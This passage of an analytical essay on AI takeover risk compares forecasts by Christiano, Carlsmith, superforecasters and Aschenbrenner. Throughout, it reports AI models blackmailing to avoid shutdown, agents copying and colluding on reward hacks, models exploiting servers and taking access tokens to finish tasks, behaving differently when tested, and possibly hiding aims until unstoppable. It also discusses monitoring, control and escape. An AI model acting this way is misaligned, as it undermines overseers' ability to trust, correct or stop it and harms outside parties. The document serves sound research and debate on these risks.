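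A faster pace can reduce the time available by bringing AGI sooner and by speeding up progress after it arrives. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the evidence from Anthropic as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. If he is right, AGI may arrive early without becoming vastly more capable within months, which would make up for some of the time lost before its arrival.

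### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind modern chatbots, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even the US president could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He also sees meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

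He offers no model to support the warning and says any number is a subjective opinion. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of takeover at about 50%. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he expects people to be more careful.

His main reason for urgency is that AI may automate AI research. He argued that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. Machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, he said, but companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it (BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026)). He also cited a test made up of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. The share that AI systems did acceptably had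 risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

Speed would worry him less if he trusted the way companies train AI. He thinks current methods produce systems that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. Penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches a system to cheat more cleverly. He also worries that thieves might steal a dangerous system that a company had built and held back, which would make it harder to slow down when slowing down mattered most.

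Timing explains more of the recent change in Paul Christiano's view than of the view itself. In 2023 he had "relatively modest timelines" of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to Patel in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). By November he put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at about two-thirds, up from a half, though he had low confidence in the data. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) writes that, apart from the dates, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

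Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the fear that a government could be overthrown within six months as an outlier view, even among people who work on such risks. Most of them think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away.

### When arrival stops separating the forecasts

If everyone accepts a premise, their disagreement must come from something else. In the three-step model, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance of arrival by 2070 and Soares gave 85%. Their overall risk estimates differ by a factor of 17, but arrival accounts for a factor of only 1.3. If both raised arrival to 100% and changed nothing else, their estimates would be 7% and 90%, still a factor of 13 apart.

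Many forecasts now come close to that certainty. Alexander puts only 25% on dates after 2045, and part of that reflects his residual worry that he is fundamentally wrong about everything. Someone with a median of 2050 would put half her probability on later dates, presumably including some after 2070, so the premise would still lower her estimate a little. But it couldn't do much to explain why one person's estimate is ten times another's.

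If AGI is certain to arrive before 2070, its arrival date can affect the risk of takeover by 2070 only by changing the conditional risk. A yes-or-no premise doesn't show this effect, because arrival in 2028 and arrival in 2060 both count as "yes", even though arrival in 2060 gives researchers and governments 32 more years. That difference would matter a great deal to the first forecaster in the table.

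The arrival date again matters directly if the cut-off is close. Suppose dangerous AI has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, as Christiano thinks it does if nobody slows down, and that an arrival would lead to takeover by the cut-off half the time. The risk for the year is then about 17%. Of the 83% chance of avoiding takeover, 67 points, or four-fifths, come from the AI not having arrived. If the cut-off is instead 2070 and the chance of arrival by then is 99%, the risk is 49.5%, and only one of the remaining 50.5 points comes from the AI not having arrived. Alignment is equally hard in both cases, and the risk is higher in the second because the later cut-off includes nearly all the worlds in which AI arrives after the first year.

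Christiano's September figures show a similar effect. His risk for three years was nearly four times his risk for one, though both came from the same view of how companies train AI. The two extra years give dangerous systems more time to arrive and more time to act, and a takeover can be slow. Alexander gives a 25% chance that the gap between AGI and the point of no return will be under three years, and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. On those numbers, a misaligned AGI that arrived in 2028 would probably not have put humanity past the point of no return by the end of 2029, so that world would count as safe in a three-year forecast.

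## The case that the difficulty of alignment decides

In the earlier comparison of time needed with time available, one forecaster was certain that alignment would take a year and another that it would take a century. For both, the risk was the same whether AGI came in two years or in thirty. The argument that difficulty decides the risk is that one of these forecasters may be roughly right. If ordinary training already produces systems that don't seek power, AGI in 2028 is fairly safe. But AGI in 2050 may be almost as dangerous as AGI in 2028 if building such systems requires a science that doesn't exist yet.

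### A range of difficulty

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the difficulty of alignment as a range over which people can spread their belief. The range runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP in between. Engineers got steam engines working largely by trial and error. Apollo was an enormous and careful project, but the physics was known. P versus NP, a question about which problems computers can solve quickly, may need ideas that nobody has had.

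Anthropic divides the possibilities for how hard alignment is into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely enough. In the pessimistic one, alignment can't be solved in practice, and the company's job is to collect evidence of that and warn everyone. Sammy Martin's ten-level scale ranks difficulty by which technique would be enough to align AI, with training on human feedback near the easy end and tools for reading a model's internal workings higher up.

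Suppose two forecasters agree about how dangerous AGI would be at each level of alignment difficulty, and disagree only about how hard alignment is.

| How hard alignment is | Risk of takeover, given AGI | Optimist's belief | Pessimist's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training is enough | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| It takes years of serious engineering | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| It takes a science that nobody has | 90% | 10% | 60% |
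| Total risk | | 19% | 63% |

Nearly half of the optimist's risk comes from the 10% chance that alignment is very hard, so she has reason to worry about a case she thinks unlikely. Olah's picture also suggests that each new research technique makes a few more of the possible worlds safe, starting with the easier ones. A technique that turned half of the middle cases into easy ones would lower both totals by about four percentage points, which is more than a fifth of the optimist's risk and about a fifteenth of the pessimist's.

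People's opinions of AI companies often depend on how hard they think alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, while someone who thinks they are much harder than that sees a grim outlook whoever is in charge.

A wide range of possible difficulty doesn't prove that difficulty matters more than timing, because extra years could matter a great deal to someone who thinks the middle row is probably right. The case is strongest for people who think alignment is probably either very easy or very hard, even if they don't know which.

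### Hard in principle, hard by comparison, hard in a race

"Alignment is hard" can mean that humanity would have to learn a great deal before anyone could build a very capable system that didn't seek power, however patient everyone was. As in Carlsmith's premise, it can also mean that such a system is much harder to build than one that merely looks safe. If a safe assistant takes a year to build and one that only passes the same tests takes a month, the company is tempted to build the second because it saves eleven months.

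Competition adds to the difficulty. A company may be unwilling to spend three extra months making its system safe if a rival is about to release its own, even though the delay would do little harm if every company waited. After leaving Anthropic, Jacob Coxon said that people there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* The critic Nathan Calvin, in a complaint that thezvi reprints, says Anthropic's latest safety policy drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks.

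A research advance could make alignment easier in principle in the same year that a new competitor makes it harder in practice. Someone who says that difficulty decides the risk, and who counts competition between developers as part of that difficulty, is partly making a claim about politics.

### Training without knowing what it taught

Yudkowsky and Soares put alignment near the hard end. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews their argument, which begins with the claim that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up billions of numbers, and a fairly simple procedure adjusts them as it works through trillions of words. Nobody can read the finished numbers and work out what the system will do. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect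 its behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the limited sense that a chess program wants to win. The program protects its queen and lays traps because this helps it win. But many wants could produce the same good behaviour in training, as with the maze system that looks for green arrows instead of exits.

In an experiment at Anthropic, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about how they were supposed to behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models trained on different documents could come out of identical alignment training with different values. This supports the pessimists' claim that good behaviour in training doesn't settle what a system values. The method also gives developers a way to influence those values, and Li and colleagues used it to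 reduce misbehaviour substantially.

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers couldn't rely on correcting a superintelligence's mistakes as they appeared, because it would combine the problems of three kinds of engineering. A space probe's faults may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. A secure computer has to withstand an intelligent attacker who looks for the one case its designers missed, and here the attacker could be the AI itself. Developers can test a system safely only while it is too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work once it is strong enough to do so, and they wouldn't get a second try if the methods failed then.

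### Many small steps

Kraus doubts that AI systems will go from weak to dangerous so abruptly. If AI improves gradually, developers can test each system, fix the problems they find and use that system to help with the next one. Like Carlsmith, he thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI training, because no engineer was there to stop evolution halfway and make changes.

Some researchers have become much more hopeful for reasons like these. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. The month before, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating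 whether machines could ever learn what people value, but language models now learn this largely from human writing. Garriga-Alonso also thinks that developers can learn from many failures, since no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over.

An AI can understand human values without acting on them. But that understanding makes one part of alignment easier, because developers no longer have to explain from scratch what "harmful" means.

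*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay written in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, describes how AI might do most of the remaining work. Developers would first train agents on research tasks that take a human expert a year, while people can still check whether the agents follow instructions. They would then ask those agents to build a system that people can trust with two-year tasks. Each system would build the next, so none would have to align one vastly more intelligent than itself. One-year agents could check a two-year agent by working in large numbers, or by asking it to forecast past events whose outcomes only they know.

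The plan depends on whether mistakes shrink or accumulate from one generation to the next. Suppose there are ten handovers, and each has an independent 95% chance of producing a successor that people can trust. The chance that all ten work is about 60%, or about 90% if each has a 99% chance. The chance is higher if later generations also repair some of the faults they inherit, as the essay suggests they might. But a single failure may ruin every later handover if a misaligned generation can hide its own aims in its successor.

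Readers of the essay objected that it assumes the hardest part, a first generation of AI that people can trust. They pointed out that Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take people an hour. A developer can check automatically whether an AI has tampered with a program's tests, but not whether a proposed change would make the next AI more trustworthy. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand fooled the human graders by learning to place itself so that it only looked as if it was holding a ball. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be fooled by alignment proposals in the same way, because they think people can't tell which ones are right.

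AI has begun to do some of this research. In August 2026 Anthropic described an automated system that searched the literature, proposed ways to train a model out of a particular fault, tried them and kept the ones that worked. It improved the scores for all ten faults it worked on without making the models less capable (Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert*). Each fault came with its own benchmark, so the system could always measure whether it had succeeded. The doubts about AI help concern problems that have no such benchmark.

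Tools for looking inside models have improved too, which could eventually let people check a system's aims without relying on its behaviour. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that neural networks are far more legible than researchers had believed. In one open model, his preliminary audit found a single main function for roughly 90% of the units it examined, though knowing what each part responds to is much less than knowing what the whole system is trying to do. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the work a meaningful advance that some people had badly oversold, and thinks Yudkowsky has become only slightly less pessimistic.

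### "AGI Ruin" after four years

In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that building AGI would kill everyone by default. Christiano replied about a week later, agreeing with roughly half of it. A critic who reviewed the list in 2026 still accepted most of its points, but concluded that Christiano's predictions had been more accurate. Christiano had expected companies to train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and AI to speed up work such as software engineering while people were still closely involved. By the spring of 2026 both had happened, without the sudden jump in ability that several of Yudkowsky's arguments relied on.

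One item on the list is that you can't build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones, because the skill carries over. The critic thought this had turned out wrong in the way that matters, because companies now spend billions of dollars on specialized training and models improve fastest at whatever they are trained on. If so, developers could train an AI to catch cheating in other AIs without making it equally good at overthrowing governments. Others replied that each generation of models is still better at nearly everything, and that an AI may not be able to do really useful alignment research without also having dangerous abilities.

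The critic complained more broadly that Yudkowsky's arguments rely heavily on phrases like "sufficiently powerful" without a definition of how powerful that is. Yudkowsky's defenders reasonably answer that danger could appear suddenly even if ability grew smoothly. Suppose that each model is only slightly more capable than the last, and that three in a row look harmless. The fourth may be just capable enough to fake its tests and tamper with the training of its successors. But this answer also means that years of good behaviour by weaker systems could never be strong evidence against the list, which leaves people arguing about theory.

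### Good behaviour that carries over

A system that could take over would face choices that nobody had been able to train or test it on. Experiments on today's models can at least measure how far good behaviour extends to situations outside their training.

In 2025, Anthropic found that its models, like those of other companies, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this. They used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose main training ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the models couldn't have read about them. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

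The obvious remedy, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, did little and brought the rate down only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The researchers then trained the model to give thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own. This worked as well as the largest set of direct examples with a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the model never had to make the choice itself.

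The quality of the advice in the training set mattered a lot. Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and further training didn't undo the gains.

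This is good evidence against the idea that training can teach a model only to repeat particular actions. It also shows how a developer could be fooled, because training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the scenarios, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

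Test scores are also less informative when a model knows it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests dropped unexpectedly to 0%. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being evaluated, so that the pre-release audit would be more informative. According to TechRadar, in April 2026 Lindsey described signs of "strategic manipulation" and concealment inside a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, that didn't always show up in its answers.

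In the summer of 2026, after it had largely dealt with the blackmail, Anthropic reported that agents in controlled tests had also altered records, hidden changes to code and coached a person who was acting for them.

Bad behaviour learned on one task can also spread to others. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this (IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*).

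These results put present-day alignment somewhere in the middle of Olah's range. Developers can make large improvements, but they have to find out by experiment which methods carry over to new situations and which only hide the problem. However, none of the models had a realistic chance of taking over. Moving from giving advice to resisting temptation in a made-up office is a real change of situation, but probably a small one compared with a model finding out for the first time that nobody could stop it.

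### Cheating in company

Most of this evidence comes from one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up bad behaviour from each other. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead.

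When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared record showed them their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labelling cheats as rejected helped, but even when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Some of them may simply have learned how to cheat, since a teammate's cheat was the only working example they had.

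Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The most important result for judging difficulty is that the same model with the same instructions could look honest alone and dishonest among other agents. A developer who tests agents one at a time may therefore overestimate how well alignment is going. But the agents gained nothing lasting by cheating, and every task had the same kind of faulty test, so the experiments don't show that a wish for power would spread in the same way. Not every model behaved like this, either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty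 test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, although in another group's study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Agents can also spread resistance to cheating. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to trick the grader. One agent found a trick anyway, and it spread in 27 minutes. In the end 14% cheated, but about a quarter reported the cheating (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). Nobody had asked them to report it. They checked suspicious proofs, complained, organized boycotts and proposed fixes to the grader (The Indian Express, *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*).

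OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was a larger and more worrying case, because it happened on real systems. METR's investigators found that around 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly. The agents divided up the search for ways to fool the grader, and some accepted failure to help the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026)). This is her impression, and the agents were still trying to pass a test. But they had organized themselves against their developer's wishes on a scale nobody had planned, which is one thing a takeover by many AIs would require.

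### Getting the task done anyway

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. When a university's public analysis tool gave an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a security flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money. Claude Haiku 4.5, practising on randomly chosen pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

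Anthropic calls most of this persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. It judged the harm minimal, and thought the false tip was probably an attempt to fill in a form with example text. None of the models was trying to keep power over anyone. Still, a system that treats restrictions as part of the task will do more damage as it gets better at working around them. If people's ability to switch it off ever got in the way of finishing a task, the same habit could turn into the power-seeking that Bostrom described.

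The company had earlier disclosed more serious incidents, in which models attacked real organizations during hacking exercises because someone had accidentally left them connected to the internet. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its intended target and tried eight times to leave the exercise, but couldn't. It then attacked a stranger's machine, used a password it found there to become administrator and collected more credentials. The possibility that the machine might belong to an outsider came up in only 1% of its recorded reasoning (SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*).

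If the model sincerely thought the machine was part of the game, this was closer to a mistake than to misalignment in Carlsmith's sense. But Anthropic itself wrote of "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", which suggests that the models believed what suited the task. According to Calvin's list, the company first told Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Better-configured tests would have prevented the attacks, but they wouldn't have changed how the models reason when they are strongly driven to finish a task.

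### High risk later, low risk now

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026)). He calls the risk from existing models low. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate is his own, not the company's.

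Hubinger's judgements about the present and the next ten years are consistent. Today's models can misbehave but can't take over, and he is concerned about systems that improve themselves and outgrow human control. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to have one. Someone who expected the methods that work on Claude to keep working on much stronger systems would have little reason to judge the two periods so differently.

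His figure still depends partly on when he expects superintelligence. If he thought all the danger came from superintelligence and gave it an 80% chance of arriving within the decade, his estimate of the risk given its arrival would be more than 12.5%. If he gave it only a 40% chance, it would be more than 25%. His figure also covers only extinction, so it leaves out takeovers that people survive, and it may include cases in which people use AI to kill everyone.

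## The case that stopping misaligned systems decides

A misaligned AI system that seeks power still has to get it, and people will probably try to stop it. Someone could expect AGI soon, expect alignment to be very hard, and still think takeover unlikely. On this view, the decisive factor is whether misaligned systems would seek and gain enough power before people stopped them, rather than timing or difficulty. The best evidence that careful people hold this view comes from a group who went through Carlsmith's report premise by premise.

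### The superforecasters' review

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions with near-term answers. Open Philanthropy gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have some of them review the report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, about half of them AI experts, worked alone and gave a probability for each of the six premises. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where they could challenge each other and revise their numbers, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone had a last chance to update in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians of those final forecasts in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

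| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment hard enough to matter | 40% | 58% |
| First three multiplied | 21% | 42% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Disempowerment is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
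| Last three multiplied | 25% | 0.5% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which cover timing, incentives and difficulty, but still reached a lower total risk. Combining their estimates for those premises with his for the last three gives a 10% risk, twice his own estimate. Combining his estimates for the first three with theirs for the last three gives 0.1%, almost fifty times lower than his own. The total therefore depends much more on whose estimates are used for the last three premises.

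Carlsmith thinks the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. It has nothing to do with stopping misaligned systems, and without it the factor of almost fifty drops to about 21, which is still very large.

The superforecasters' medians also imply about a 10% chance that misaligned systems will do at least a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagree much more about whether such a disaster would grow into permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith puts the chance at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

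### How steady the 1% is

Multiplying the six May medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the median overall estimate. The two needn't match, because the median of many people's totals generally isn't the product of their medians for each premise. But some individuals' own forecasts were also hard to reconcile. One AI expert's six probabilities multiply to less than 0.01%, but the expert's overall estimate was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but that expert's overall estimate was 15%. Good Judgment had asked the reviewers whether the step-by-step format lowered their numbers, and it seems to have lowered these two experts' numbers a lot.

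Between September and May the median overall estimate rose from 0.3% to 1%, even though the product of the median premises fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. New people had joined, which may explain some of this, but it would still be unwise to rely much on the exact figure. The pattern across premises is more reliable, because in both rounds the group's estimates were higher than Carlsmith's on each of the first three premises and well below his on high-impact failures and disempowerment.

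The superforecasters were less optimistic on a separate question. They put the chance that loss of control causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI exists by 2070. That is close to the 7% conditional risk in Carlsmith's three-step version, though his figure is for 2070. The superforecasters may therefore be optimistic about 2070 partly because they expect any catastrophe to come later.

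### Why they expect people to stop it

Forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute had given reasons for similar doubts. Some expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious, and others expected regulation to work. One team pointed out that an AI trying to seize chip supplies, mines and robot factories would have to deal with the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. Forecasters on the other side replied that people would hand over critical systems anyway, because AI would run them much more efficiently.

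Many teams also stressed how hard it would be to kill everybody, including people in remote villages and on small islands. This is a good reason to doubt extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, but it gives little reason to doubt takeover, since an AI could control the world's governments and factories and leave those people alone.

Participants in the tournament may not have tested these reasons very hard. One of them, commenting on Carlsmith's post, wrote that there was barely any arguing, at least in their own group. The Forecasting Research Institute's next project was more thorough. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading and debate in 2023 between eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts worried about AI. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential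 catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried expert put it at 20%.

They had similar views on when AI would become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried experts 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in over 95% of economically relevant fields. The institute traced the gap in their risk estimates to four main disagreements: how well society would respond to dangerous AI, how long AI would take to get far ahead of people at everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, and how hard it would be to kill everyone.

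The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2450, and the worried experts' was 2045. If the sceptics are right, people will have centuries to practise correcting AI systems they can still defeat. Their confidence that people can correct misaligned AI therefore rests partly on expecting AI to improve slowly after it matches people at most work.

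### Many powers, each watching the others

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) argues more fully for correction in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, his review of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. He accepted Carlsmith's numbers for incentives, difficulty and trillion-dollar failures. But he halved the chance of disempowerment to 20%, cut the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe to 50%, and thought APS systems were only 25% likely by 2070. His overall risk estimate was about 0.5%, or 1.3% with Carlsmith's timelines.

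Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. He describes China as one such agent, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and probably a desire for power. He worries about China, but he expects competition to restrain it, as laws and markets restrain Amazon. He argues that a misaligned AI would face the same sort of opposition. By the time it appeared, its opponents would have plenty of AI of their own, including specialized systems for cyber defence. If it did something frightening and failed, governments might ban such systems while other AIs helped researchers solve alignment.

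He also thinks AI is easy to attack because it needs computers. Navies could stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith replied that training a system takes far more computing than running it, so after training, a dangerous system might need only a small share of the world's computers. It might buy that share, steal it or persuade people to provide it. Its computers might also belong to a company or government that saw no reason to destroy them.

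Carlsmith's main reply is that a balance of power among AIs could leave people with no power. No single human rules the world, and humans constantly constrain one another, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens. He imagines a world of powerful AIs that each aim to get clicks for a different website. They could hold one another in check indefinitely while people became too weak to matter. Aschenbrenner needs to show that people, with the tools they can control, would remain one of the competing powers.

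His evidence about human caution is harder to dismiss. Regulators paused a COVID-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects while the virus was spreading. In 2020 no country deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines faster, though he thinks this could have brought vaccination forward by six months or more and given a country a huge advantage. If competition always pushed countries into taking risks, one of them should have tried it. Carlsmith granted that this helps, but cited gain-of-function research as a case where people had been much less careful. Soares cited it too when he argued that governments waste their warnings. A vaccine also stays off the market until a regulator approves it, whereas American AI developers had only a voluntary security review as of late 2026, so caution about AI requires somebody to act.

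### Defenders with the same flaw

Aschenbrenner thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI to fight another, so that the American military's AI would defend against China's. He found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way and then work together against people.

Carlsmith answers that misaligned systems don't have to work together. If nobody has discovered how to build an APS system that won't seek power, then any APS system that anyone builds might seek it. The American and Chinese systems could genuinely be enemies and both be misaligned. A commander who wants his misaligned system to win has to give it more resources and freedom to act, which is what he should be most afraid of doing.

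Suppose a company thinks each of its AIs has a 40% chance of being misaligned, and it has one of them monitor another. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are misaligned is 16%. If they come from the same training method, and that method either works or doesn't, the chance is 40%, and the monitor adds no protection when the company needs it. Real systems probably fall between these cases. The company can improve its odds by using a monitor from a different developer, or one too weak to be dangerous, though a weak monitor may miss what a stronger system is doing.

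Carlsmith found some comfort in a world of many AIs. He expected complicated bargaining between people and misaligned systems that weren't yet overwhelmingly powerful, rather than a single bloc of AIs united against humanity, and he thought people should try to reward AIs for exposing each other. But he called most methods of containing misaligned systems "a temporary fix, if it works at all". He thought specialized tools, better security and control of the world's armies might keep people competitive for a while, but that as AI improved, people would eventually need powerful systems that were aligned.

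If that is right, the ability to correct misaligned systems can't be fully separated from the difficulty of alignment. Good defences could decide whether people survive the first dangerous systems, but their long-run value would depend on whether anyone used the extra time to make alignment work. A forecast that stops at 2070 could include the temporary success but leave out a later failure.

### Waiting until nobody can stop it

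Aschenbrenner found deception a compelling objection to his own view. An AI might seem harmless for ten years while people gradually gave it control of their armies, and then reveal its goals. He thought this unlikely, because the system would have to behave well in every test and through years of use, and rival governments would have to trust the same or very similar systems. Otherwise, a large enough opposing army could still stop it.

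Carlsmith thinks a system that wants power and cares about a long enough future has an obvious reason to hide this from people who could retrain it, though he wasn't imagining one system that fools the whole world. A system might also take power in small amounts that nobody reverses. An AI that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money there could become one more problem the world lived with, like organized crime.

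If some misaligned systems wait before trying to gain power, defenders' record of past successes becomes misleading. Suppose defenders currently stop 95% of attempts. An impulsive system tries now, and defenders probably catch it and learn from it. A patient system waits until its chance of being stopped has fallen to 20%. Until then, defenders see only attempts by impulsive systems, and their record stays at 95%.

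But waiting is risky for an AI too. Its developers may replace it with a newer model that has different aims, or a rival AI may take power first. An AI facing those risks might try to take power despite poor odds, which would give people the kind of warning that Aschenbrenner expects. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were similarly impulsive. They were trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to wait, and people found out what they had done. The incident is therefore better evidence of how well people catch careless systems than of how they would do against patient ones.

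### Useful power and total power

A system has a reason to wait for its chance only if it wants a great deal of power in the first place. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently and catastrophically.

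The argument for takeover needs the third claim, but most of the support is for the first. An agent that finds power useful may still have stronger reasons not to seize it, like the employee in Carlsmith's example who has a chance to steal $10 million.

Showing that an AI is misaligned doesn't show that it would take over. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or value something else so much that enough of it would outweigh that loss. Thorstad accepts that training can produce goals nobody intended. For example, one program that learned to open chests with keys ended up collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he argues that many such examples depend on very simple programs, and that none comes close to the failure that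 takeover requires.

Thorstad also tried an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI ordered to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments faster. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had no other aim. It answered that it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer is weak evidence of how a model would behave, since Claude Sonnet 4 could presumably also have explained what is wrong with blackmail and sabotage, yet it misbehaved in 22% of Anthropic's tests of such behaviour.

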